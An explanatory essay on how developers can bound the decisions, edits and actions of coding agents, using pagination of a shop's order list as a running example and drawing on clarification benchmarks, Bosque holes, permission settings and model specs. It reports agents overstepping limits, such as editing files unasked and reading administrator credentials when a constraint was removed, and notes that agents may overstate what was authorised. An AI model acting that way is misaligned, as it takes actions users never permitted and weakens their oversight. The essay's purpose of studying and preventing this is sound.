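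In those cases, whether an agent keeps to the boundary depends heavily on the model. Given the same general instructions and sessions, Kimi K3 edited files in response to questions about five times as often as GPT-5.6 Terra. But a good result in one harness may not carry over to another. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Sonnet 4.6 overreached more than twice as often as GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, but less than half as often in Codex CLI. A developer who changes the model or the harness would need to check again whether the agent keeps to the same written rules.

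## When should an agent ask instead of filling a gap?

Even a well-kept boundary leaves the agent many gaps that it may fill, and it will fill some of them in ways the developer dislikes. It can avoid some of these mistakes by putting a clarifying question to the developer first, but each question takes the developer's time. If p is the chance that the agent's own fill would be wrong, C is the cost of a wrong fill and q is the cost of the question, the agent should ask when

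p · C > q

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer doesn't want numbered pages, and rebuilding the order list would take 60 minutes. Guessing would then waste 0.30 × 60 = 18 minutes on average. If answering a question takes the developer 5 minutes, including the time to get back to other work, the agent should ask. If the customer list already has numbered pages, the chance of a wrong guess may be only 5%. Guessing would then waste 3 minutes on average, so the agent should build numbered pages and mention the choice when it reports back. With these times, the agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess is above 5/60, or about 8%.

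This calculation assumes that the developer's answer fills the gap. Some developers will reply "whatever you think", and others won't know what they want until they see it. If a question fills the gap with probability r, it saves r · p · C on average. In the example, a question that fills the gap half the time saves 9 minutes on average and is still worth asking, but one that fills it a quarter of the time saves 4.5 minutes and isn't.

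Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general version that allows for partial answers and any number of options. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. Let V be the expected value of its best choice given those probabilities. Then

value of a question = (expected V after the answer) − (V now)

The agent asks the question whose value most outweighs the burden of asking it, and stops when no question is worth that burden. A question has no value if every answer leads to an equally good result, however unsure the agent is. For example, the agent may have no idea what the developer would call a helper function, but any clear name will do.

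Dong and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones, such as asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, with no programming. The rule also uses the model's own probabilities, so a model that is confident but wrong will calculate that it needn't ask.

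The rule applies only to gaps that the agent may fill. The developer decides whether the accounting export may stop at fifty orders, so the agent should ask even if it is fairly sure of the answer.

### A model that left holes where it was unsure

An early code-completion model made a similar trade-off within single lines of code. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Complete Code with Sketches*, built Grammformer, which suggests the next line of a program and can leave holes in it. In one example, the programmer has just stored the program's first command-line argument in a variable called `target`. The next line will probably store the second argument, but nothing indicates what the programmer will call it. Grammformer suggests:

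```
■ = sys.argv[2]
```

The programmer's actual line was `ID = sys.argv[2]`.

Grammformer starts with a placeholder, such as "expression", for a whole piece of code and replaces one placeholder at a time with something more detailed. One part of the model selects which placeholder to expand, and another writes the expansion. The first part can also stop expanding, which leaves any remaining placeholders as holes.

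The score that Guo and colleagues designed for such suggestions rewards a hole when a guess would be risky. A hole counts as matching any text. A suggestion that doesn't match the programmer's line scores 0, and one that does match scores the share of the line's tokens that it got right. The line above has eight tokens, so the suggestion with a hole scores 7/8 = 0.875. Guessing a name would score 1 if the guess were right and 0 if it were wrong, so the guess pays only if it has more than an 87.5% chance of being right. (In training, Guo and colleagues averaged this score with a more lenient one, which lowers the threshold somewhat.)

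Grammformer's completions were 10–50% more accurate than those of ordinary models, but its score weights every token equally. A variable name and a default page size each count as one token, but only the page size can cut the accounting export short. Uncertainty about the text also differs from uncertainty about the behaviour, because two differently written programs can do the same thing.

### Asking about an input on which candidates differ

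To find a choice that affects behaviour, a tool can compare what different candidate programs do. A solver that returns the first fill it finds doesn't show that other fills would also have passed. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, dealt with this problem for short programs without loops. Their method learns from examples supplied by an oracle, which is anything that can give the correct output for an input. If the oracle is a person, the method works as follows:

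1. Find a program that fits all the examples so far.
2. Look for a second program that also fits them, and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. This is called a distinguishing input.
3. If there is one, ask the person for the correct output, add it to the examples and go back to step 1.
4. If there is none, return the program, because every remaining candidate behaves the same way.

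In the web shop, one candidate program might return an empty list for a page past the end, while another returns the last page again. With twelve pages of orders, the two programs return the same result for page 7 but different results for page 13. The agent can therefore ask a question that the developer can answer without reading any code: "If there are 12 pages and someone opens page 13, should they see an empty list or page 12?"

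Later systems use language models to write the candidates. ClarifyGPT samples several programs for the same request, runs them on generated inputs and asks a question if their outputs differ. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) expresses this test as an entropy. Sort the programs into clusters that behave alike, and let pᵢ be the share of programs in cluster i. The entropy is

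H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If all ten programs return an empty list for page 13, H is 0 and ClarifyGPT asks nothing. If seven return an empty list and three return page 12, H is about 0.88, and ClarifyGPT treats any value above 0 as a sign of ambiguity. The system in *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) groups candidates by behaviour and presents the groups as options in a multiple-choice question.

The comparison can reveal a difference only if the inputs trigger it. For example, comparing the server's replies might not distinguish numbered pages from infinite scroll.

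### When all the candidates agree

The candidate programs may also all reflect the same wrong choice. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. Since the programs gave the same results, nothing prompted a question.

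Richter and Papadakis tested three models on versions of simple Python tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. They drew ten programs per task from each model. Depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved alike in 50% to 73% of the tasks, and in 23% to 55% they were all wrong in the same way. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model couldn't solve the task rather than because it misread the description, but ClarifyGPT's test would miss them either way.

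Sampling more programs makes it less likely that a reading is missed. Richter and Papadakis calculate that about 300 samples per task would bring the chance of an unseen reading below 1%, with 95% confidence. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, that would cost over $391 for 378 small tasks. Even then, the guarantee covers only readings that the model itself would produce, so more samples won't reveal the accounting export if the model never considers it.

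Alternatively, an agent can name the question first and then write programs that answer it differently. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, had models list the open points in a request, write two throwaway programs for each point, and look for an input that makes the two programs behave differently. They found such an input for 37 of 40 planted decisions. When Mitsui asked a model to review requirements for ambiguities, it found the planted one in all 30 reviews, but it listed a median of seven points per review, more than a developer would want to answer.

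*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) filters such lists. It first removes questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it takes two plausible answers and has a model write three programs for each answer. It then runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more of the programs for each answer agree on an output and the two answers' outputs differ. Requiring this agreement makes it less likely that a bug in one program will trigger a question. After each reply from the user, a model decides which of the kept questions to ask next, if any.

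Fang and colleagues tested the method on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with at most five questions per task. The table shows averages over four models. A question counts as useful if it matches one on the benchmark's reference list.

| Method | Questions asked that were useful | Reference questions that the method asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | 41.6% | 19.3% |
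| A second agent reviews the decision | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

CONTRA did best on both measures, but it still missed more than 60% of the reference questions, and more than half of the questions it asked weren't on the reference list. With GPT-5-mini, running the programs raised the share of CONTRA's questions that were useful from 28.0% to 36.2%, but lowered the share of reference questions it asked from 38.9% to 34.6%.

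### Do agents notice that something is missing?

Most agents don't use such a filter, and the model decides whether to ask. Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya et al.) gave agents either a full problem report or a version shortened by GPT-4o, and checked whether they asked a question within their first three turns. An agent should ask when the report is shortened and not when it is full, so one that always asks, or never does, is right about half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions under three instructions.

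| Model | "You may ask" | "Check that nothing is missing" | "Asking is critical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 74 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 | 84 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 | 57 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Stronger encouragement to ask didn't reliably improve the models' judgment. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instruction. Under the middle instruction, Llama asked questions about 95% of the reports that were already complete. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better.

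In a separate experiment, the agents had to ask questions about the short reports. The answers raised the number of problems they solved by up to 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many as it did with the full reports. Because asking was required, the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have asked unprompted. The Claude Sonnet models usually searched the code first and asked roughly four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, some of which it could have answered by reading the code.

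*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) also measured how efficiently agents ask. It took 750 programming problems and made three versions of each, one without its goal, one without a technical condition and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. A script played the user. Over a whole conversation, GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing conditions, averaging 1.49 turns for each one it recovered. Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.40. These results look far better than CONTRA's, but every task in ClarEval has something missing, so an agent loses nothing by always asking.

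*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for setting boundaries because it separates missing limits from other missing information. The study took 48 practical computer tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or absent. Context means details such as which input file to use, and constraints are rules about what the agent may do or access. Five models ran in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows percentages of runs. A run succeeds if the agent completes the task and obeys every constraint in the original version.

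| What was unclear | Agent asked | Completed | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 31.8 | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 15.6 | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraint missing | 4.9 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

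Agents asked least often about missing constraints, which, unlike a missing goal, don't stop the work and so give the agent less reason to ask. Agents completed slightly more tasks without the constraints than with full instructions, but each time they completed one without them, they broke at least one of the original constraints. In one task, setting up online storage, the agents read a file of administrator credentials when the instruction not to read it was removed.

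The 0% is harsh, since nobody had told the agents the rules they broke, and the researchers had deliberately supplied tools that made breaking them easy. But real developers also leave rules unstated, and these results suggest that few agents will ask about them. A developer who forgets to state a limit, such as "the export must still return every order", can't rely on the agent to ask about it.

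The last column is an estimate because the agents received no replies. For each run in which the agent asked, Huang and colleagues substituted that agent's average result under full instructions. With constraints missing, agents asked in 4.9% of runs, and the average substituted for those runs was 64.8%, which gives 0.049 × 0.648 = 3.2%. The estimate assumes that one question would be enough to get all the missing information. How often agents asked also varied by harness, from 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks in three harnesses to 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw.

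### Which questions are worth the developer's time

An agent that decides to ask still has to choose a question the developer can answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different kinds of information from problem reports and examined which missing information was associated with failure. Error details, such as the message the program printed, mattered most, followed by guidance on how to fix the problem. A description of the expected behaviour mattered less. The researchers treat this order as a trend rather than a firm ranking because the uncertainty ranges overlap. They also argue that the information people omit most often isn't the most useful, but the paper's table and text give opposite figures for what people omit most.

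The order probably wouldn't hold for a new feature such as pagination, where there is no error to report and the agent mostly needs to know the expected behaviour.

The findings on which questions people can answer should carry over more easily. People could usually answer questions about something they could see or do, such as sharing an error message or naming a software version. They usually couldn't answer questions about a program's internal workings, such as the order in which its layers run. For the order list, "Do staff send each other links to a particular page?" is a better question than "Should pagination use offsets or cursors?", and its answer may settle the same technical choice.

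The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that only writes clarifying questions. They compared it with GPT-5 on 250 shortened reports, and the same agent did the repairs in both cases.

| Source of questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

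CLARITI solved only three more problems than GPT-5, so its main advantage was asking about two fewer questions per problem. Training it without answerability reduced the share of problems solved to 24.4%, barely above the rate for asking no questions.

Even with the full training, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, and GPT-5's share was about the same. If that were the chance of a useful reply about the order list, the question that seemed to save 18 minutes would save only 0.37 × 18 = 6.7 minutes on average, barely more than the 5 minutes it takes.

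### What the benchmarks leave out

In most of these tests, a model or a script plays the user. It replies at once, however many questions the agent asks, and it has been given the missing details. In Ambig-SWE, those details include which files need changing. A real developer may be in a meeting, or may give a hasty answer that turns out to be wrong.

The researchers also created most of the gaps by deleting details from complete descriptions, so each of these gaps had a correct answer that someone had already written down. A real developer may never have thought about what should happen when a user requests page 13 of 12. Deletion also makes gaps easier to notice. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally incomplete reports contain more code, error messages and links than the artificially shortened ones, so a real report can look complete when it isn't.

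The drawbacks of asking are mostly absent too, and they grow when the agent works alone for hours. *LHAW* (2026) divides them into the interruption, the time the work stands still, and the user's declining trust in an agent that keeps asking. If the agent asks a 5-minute question at 11 p.m. and the developer replies at 8 a.m., the question delays the work by nine hours unless the agent can work on something else in the meantime.

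Waiting to ask also has a downside. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at fixed points during a task, whether or not the agents had asked for it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of tool-use tasks.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
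| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal late was no better than never learning it, because the agent had already built the wrong thing. That result comes from small samples of non-programming tasks. On a set of code repairs, supplying a missing constraint late still helped. The success rate was 68% when the constraint arrived nine-tenths of the way through, compared with 56% when it never arrived. If a developer remembers the accounting export halfway through the job, it is still worth mentioning.

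On their own, agents asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of them, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

It seems best for the agent to read the code first, then ask its questions together before it starts writing. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared this with letting agents ask throughout the work, using 100 tasks per model in which the agent built new software for a client. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and seven only when the agent could keep asking. With GLM-5.3 Flash, the numbers were 29 and three. However, some gaps appear only once the work is under way, when the developer may no longer be available to answer.

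### Filling the gap and making it easy to undo

The agent can also fill the gap, tell the developer what it assumed and keep the choice easy to reverse, so that a wrong choice takes less time to correct. If the page size is a single named setting, changing it takes a minute or two, so even a 30% chance of a wrong value doesn't justify a 5-minute question.

The method saves less when the choice affects a lot of code, as the style of navigation does. Suppose the agent builds the navigation as a separate part, so that replacing it straight away takes 10 minutes instead of 60, and reading the agent's note takes 1 minute. With the same 30% chance of being wrong, the average cost is

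1 + 0.30 × 10 = 4 minutes

This is slightly less than the 5 minutes for asking. But it assumes that the developer reads the note. If the developer misses it half the time, and then needs the full 60 minutes to fix a wrong choice, the average cost becomes

1 + 0.30 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60) = 11.5 minutes

With these numbers, reporting is better than asking only if the developer misses fewer than about 7% of the notes. Reporting also can't help with effects nobody can undo, such as a month-end report that accountants have already sent with orders missing.

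A note about an assumption is easier to notice next to the choice it describes. *Specifications* (2024) suggests that models mark their assumptions inside the answer. For example, a model asked how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris could give the flying time and italicize "flying". Similarly, a coding agent could begin its report with "Past the last page, staff see an empty list (my assumption)".

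Mitsui tested a stricter kind of record, the "decision pin". It consists of the name of the open point, an input for which two ways of settling it give different results, and the result a person chose. For the order list, a pin might be "past the last page; page 13 of 12; empty list". The agent can use the pin as a guide while writing the code, and a program can then run the input to check the result.

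Ordinary tests often don't record such choices. Of 600 test suites that models wrote for Mitsui's tasks, 42.7% had no test that could distinguish the two readings. The pins identified the intended decision in 85% of tasks with one model and 90% with another. When Mitsui used them to check 703 separately written programs, the results matched the benchmark's own in 96% to 97% of cases. Models given a pin produced the chosen result for its input in all 210 attempts. On other inputs, pins did no better than a written rule with clear conditions for when it applied, so their main advantage is that a program can check them.

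Mitsui's pins record choices that a person makes before the final code exists, so the agent still has to ask the developer a question for each pin. An agent could write the same kind of record for its own assumption and mark it as unconfirmed. The developer would then see a concrete case and its result, and could reject the result without reading the code. Mitsui tested the record on small functions but didn't study how people review it, so it's still unknown how many wrong assumptions developers would catch this way.

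## How can permitted gaps be written down for a working agent?

After deciding which gaps an agent may fill, a developer has to write the decision down where the agent, or the software around it, will use it. The developer can do this in five places: the request itself, an instruction file in the project, a written specification, a hole in the code, and the permission settings of the harness. The table shows what a developer can specify in each place about the decisions the agent may make, the code it may edit and the actions it may take.

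| Place | Decisions | Edits | Actions | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | In words | In words | In words | Nothing |
| Instruction file | Standing rules, in words | Standing rules, in words | Standing rules, in words | Nothing |
| Written specification | Required behaviour | Rarely | Rarely | Tests or a verifier, for the parts a program can check |
| Hole in the code | One per hole | Only the hole, if something protects the rest | Only if the language tracks effects | Compiler, verifier or runtime |
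| Permission settings | No | By file or folder | By tool, command or network access | The harness or its sandbox |

A harness can reliably enforce permission settings, but those settings can't specify which decisions the agent may make. For example, the harness can block the agent from writing to `invoices.scala`, but it can't detect that a new line in `OrderList.scala` determines what staff see past the last page.

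### Requests and instruction files

The request is a good place for limits on a single task, and an instruction file is a good place for rules that apply to every task, such as "lists in this shop use numbered pages". Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md, and GitHub's Copilot has an equivalent.

Short, specific rules seem to be worth writing. One line in CLAUDE.md stopped two of the three models Lim and Neo tested from overriding locked files, while the twelve general rules that Do and colleagues tried had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues put every constraint in writing, agents broke a constraint in fewer than 1% of completed runs.

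Longer instruction files are riskier because an agent may read a requirement into them that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit AGENTS.md and their task prompts to keep them from bloating the context, the text the model works from.

The weight of a sentence can also depend on how it reaches the model. Under the Model Spec's chain of command (OpenAI, 2025), tool output has no authority by default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an October 2025 clarification that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. So when an agent opens a file and finds the comment "the accounting export depends on this", the comment is closer to evidence than to an order. If the harness puts the same sentence into the conversation as an instruction,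 the model has a stronger reason to obey it.

In these documents, "developer" means whoever builds a product on the model, and the programmer who types the request is the "user". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. If a harness's built-in instructions tell the agent to carry on until the task is done, and the programmer tells it to stop and ask, the agent may follow the harness.

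### Permission settings

By 2025, all three products had permission settings, which apply even if the model misreads the request. Claude Code's settings could allow an action, forbid it or require approval first, and a rule could apply to a tool, a command or a file path. Codex separated the sandbox, which limits what commands can access, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent has to stop for approval. Copilot's command-line agent let people allow or deny individual tools.

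For the pagination task, the developer might allow the agent to edit the order list's files and run the test suite, require approval for edits anywhere else, and keep the password for the shared database out of the sandbox. The agent then can't insert ten thousand invented orders where colleagues would see them, even if it thinks the request permits that.

A rule that stops the editing tool from changing `invoices.scala` may not stop a script the agent writes and runs from changing it, but a sandbox can block both. The settings, like a specification, have to be kept where the agent can't edit them.

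### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI added its principle on scope to the Model Spec in September 2025. Its release notes compare the agent to a consultant who works under a scope of work agreed with the client. The October 2025 text recommends that OpenAI's models and platform keep this agreement as a record with named fields. For the order list, the record might look like this:

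```
allowed_tools:       edit files, run tests
tool_constraints:    edit only orders/ and tests/orders/
latest_time:         18:00 today
max_cost:            $10
additional_details:  Choose a page size from 10 to 100.
                     Ask before changing what the
                     accounting export returns.
```

A harness can check the first four fields by itself. The decisions end up in the last field, which is free text, so only the model can apply them.

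The 2025 text also requires a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates to must work under the same scope and follow later changes to it and orders to stop. Some activities, such as acquiring resources or starting further agents, need explicit authorisation.

The product can fix the scope in advance, or the agent can negotiate it with the user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant restates the job with a budget of $4,000, a 24-hour deadline and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights. A coding agent could do the same: "I'll build numbered pages of 25, like the customer list, and leave the accounting export as it is. Is that right?" Correcting this draft takes the developer less effort than writing one. But the draft can include only the gaps that the agent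 noticed. If the agent has never looked at the export, the developer will approve a scope that doesn't mention it.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec changes some of the surrounding rules. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a model that faces something unclear, sensitive or costly should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently. In one example, an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when the bank details on an invoice have changed. The accounting export is also a different circumstance, because permission to change how the shop fetches orders was given with the order page in mind.

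Cornelißen also reports that preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. Written rules are therefore more dependable, but also more harmful when they are outdated.

Mowshowitz notes two more changes. Under the new text, models should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. The principle on controlling side effects has also moved from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can override it explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets this move but relays an assessment from Anthropic's Opus model that it makes no functional difference. The move gives developers another reason to avoid loose phrases such as "do whatever it takes".

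Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers scope as part of professional conduct and has no equivalent of the record. Under it, Claude should stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste hours, Claude should look for a way to ask someone, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action. If it can't see how to do the task as specified, it should report that rather than get around a safeguard.

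These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI states in the Spec that its production models don't yet fully reflect it, so a developer can reasonably expect the models to follow the passages on scope, but nothing in those passages enforces this.

### Marking the hole in the program itself

A hole marks the place in a program where a decision is still open. Most languages have no standard notation for holes, so programmers leave a TODO comment or make the unfinished function stop with an error. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* adds a notation for holes to Bosque, a language that Mark Marron of the University of Kentucky is designing so that people, agents and checking tools can reason about it easily.

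A developer or an agent writes `?_` where code is missing. The hole can stand for one value, as in `?_ -> Int`, or for the whole body of a function. It can have a name, a description, conditions on the result and a link to examples. In roughly this notation, the gap past the last page becomes:

```
%** Page to show when staff ask for one past the end.
    0 means an empty list. **%
function pastEnd(page: Int, last: Int): Int
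    requires page > last;
    ensures $result == 0i || $result == last;
{
    ?_pastEnd(examples = true);
}
```

The `ensures` line allows only an empty list or the last page, but it doesn't require the agent to be consistent. If page 12 is the last page, a function that returns it for page 13 and an empty list for page 14 would also pass. An example for page 13 wouldn't rule this out, because it fixes only that one case.

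As in a sketch, the conditions can be too loose. In one of the paper's examples, a hole stands for the absolute value of a number, but the condition requires only a result of at least 0, so a function that always returns 0 would pass.

Bosque has a checker called SUNDEW, which looks for an input that breaks a condition or shows that none exists. For a function that returns the sign of a number, SUNDEW took 7 milliseconds to show that the result always lies between −1 and 1. The function is tiny, and Bosque makes such proofs easier by having no loops and limiting how programs change data. SUNDEW also has to limit the length of text and lists to settle every question automatically. A web shop written in Python would have to be rewritten in Bosque to use any of this.

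### Filling holes while people use the program

*A-JIT* (Marron and Barr, 2026), short for agentic just-in-time construction, goes further and proposes leaving holes in a program that people are already using. Its main example is a function that converts a weather forecast to metric units. The new format allows the rainfall figure to be absent, so the type permits 0 inches of rain to become either 0 millimetres or no figure at all. The choice can matter because some other programs treat a missing field differently from a zero. The developer settles it by adding a condition that 0 inches becomes no figure, and leaves the rest of the function as a hole.

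When the running program reaches the hole, it works as follows:

1. The runtime looks for a recorded example with the same input. If it finds one, it returns the recorded output.
2. Otherwise, a model produces an output for this one input, which the system checks against the types and conditions, or it writes the missing function.
3. If the model isn't confident, or several outputs are plausible, the runtime can ask the user. It can also try the alternatives on separate copies of the execution.
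4. Once there are enough examples, the model uses them to write the complete function.

An agent can also add a hole itself. Suppose someone asks a spreadsheet assistant to select every submission that hasn't arrived by August 24. It's unclear whether that includes the 24th and which time zone applies. Today's agents usually assume an answer. In the proposed system, the agent could write the clear part of the command and insert an operation that triggers a question about the date.

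I would expect the difficulty to lie in who gets the question.

The runtime prompts whoever is using the program to choose. If a staff member tries to open page 13 when there are only 12, that person may know what would be convenient but lack the authority to choose for everyone else. An accountant would be a good person to ask about the export, but the month-end report would be delayed until they answered.

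The runtime also asks only if it detects a choice. Richter and Papadakis found that a model's attempts often share the same wrong reading, and in that case nothing would prompt a question. Marron and Barr have made the Bosque systems public, but their paper offers a design and a worked example rather than an experiment, so it gives no evidence of how often the runtime would ask when it should.

### The pagination request, gap by gap

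For an ordinary codebase, the developer can write the permitted gaps as a table and then put each part of it where something can enforce it. Here is a table for the order list.

| Gap | Place | Allowed fills | Check | Who decides if several pass | What the agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and structure of helper code | `OrderList.scala` | Any | The project compiles and its tests pass | Agent | Nothing |
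| Default page size | One named setting in `OrderList.scala` | 10 to 100 | A refinement type or a test | Agent, matching the customer list if possible | The number |
| Navigation | `order-list.html` | Numbered pages | A test follows the link to page 7 | Agent, for the look of the links | Nothing |
| Sort order | `OrderList.scala` | Newest first, with ties broken by a column that never repeats | A test with many orders on one date, and a look at the sort line | Agent | The column |
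| Page past the end | `OrderList.scala` | An empty list or the last page | A test that asks for page 13 of 12 | Agent | The choice, marked as an assumption |
| Orders in the accounting export | The function that fetches orders | Every order, until the developer decides otherwise | Old and new exports match on a copy of the database | Developer | A question, with a list of the function's callers |

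The agent can write the helper code however it likes and choose a page size within a set range, but it can't decide how the export should behave. The export still needs a provisional fill, because the agent may reach that gap at 11 p.m., when there may be nobody to ask. The natural provisional fill is to keep the old behaviour. The agent can write a separate function that fetches one page of orders, leave the old function for the export, and finish the order page while it waits for an answer.

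The sort order needs two checks because a test can pass by luck. A database may always return tied orders in the same sequence on a small test set but in a different sequence on the live system. A person or a second program also has to confirm that the sort ends with a column that breaks ties, such as the order number.

The developer can turn the "place" column into permission settings, "allowed fills" into types or holes, and "check" into tests that the agent can't edit. The last two columns have to go into the request or an instruction file, because current tools do little to enforce them. A harness could require the agent's report to include a line for every row, but it couldn't verify that each line was true, and the report would still omit any gap that neither the developer nor the agent had thought of.

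Developers don't need to write all six rows for a staff page, and few would. Most of these gaps are easy to fill differently later, so most of the benefit comes from the row about the export. A shorter version fits in the request: "Add pagination to the order list, with numbered pages of 10 to 100 orders. The accounting export must still return every order. Tell me what you assumed."

### Listing what is allowed, or what is forbidden

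The developer's rules will miss some cases, so the boundary needs a default for them. It can forbid whatever isn't listed or allow whatever isn't forbidden. Omissions are easier to notice under the first default, because the agent is blocked when it needs a file the developer forgot to list, and the developer hears about it. Under the second, the agent makes any change the developer forgot to forbid, and the developer may never find out.

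This favours forbidding unlisted edits and actions. Edits and actions are few enough to list by folder or by tool, and a harness can enforce the list. The payment example in the Bosque paper applies this default to information. A program calls a chat agent to work out half of a lunch bill from a message, and gives it an empty environment. The agent therefore can't read the payment credentials, even though no rule forbids it.

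The same default wouldn't work for decisions, because the agent would have to ask about every small choice. It makes more sense to let the agent make any decision that isn't reserved, and to reserve decisions by kind as well as by name. For example, the rule "Ask before changing what any other page, program or person receives" covers the export without mentioning it. The agent still has to recognise that a change falls under the rule, so the comparison of old and new exports stays in the table.

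OpenAI's 2025 text mixes the defaults similarly. It prohibits high-risk activities unless someone has authorised them, but lets the model make reasonable assumptions about smaller trade-offs if they would be acceptable across the plausible readings of what the user wants.

### Asking for a wider scope midway

A strict default is workable only if the agent can get the limit changed. Under the 2025 Model Spec, an agent should notify the user and seek approval when it can't complete the task within the scope, or when a wider scope would substantially improve the result. The index on the date column is an example of the second case. The agent might write: "Page 1 takes eight seconds to load. An index on `order_date` would fix that, but it changes the database schema. Dropping the index would undo the change. Should I add it? I'm finishing the rest without it." The developer can answer in a few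 seconds while the agent keeps working.

The harness then has to take the answer into account. If F is the set of changes permitted at the start and A is the set approved since, it should accept the patch only if

changes(patch) ⊆ F ∪ A

The harness, and not the agent, should keep the record of A, because an agent may overstate what the user has authorised.

The Bosque paper shows how a program could require such an approval. Its function for transferring money accepts an amount only if it is within the payment limit or if a log of events contains the user's approval for that payee and that amount. An approval to send Tom $22.75 doesn't cover $200. The system writes the log, and neither developers nor agents can alter it. SUNDEW can also examine an agent's script before it runs and report that the amount might exceed the limit and that the script never requests approval. A tool can detect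 the missing question here because the limit is a number and the transfer goes through a single function. The decision about "what any other page receives" has no such function to attach a condition to.

Approvals should also expire. Cornelißen reports that, under the new Model Spec, a request made in one context shouldn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so. A harness with a "don't ask again" button makes it easy to turn a single approval into a lasting permission. A developer who clicks it to get today's index added may have given the agent permission to change the schema next month, during a task unrelated to orders.
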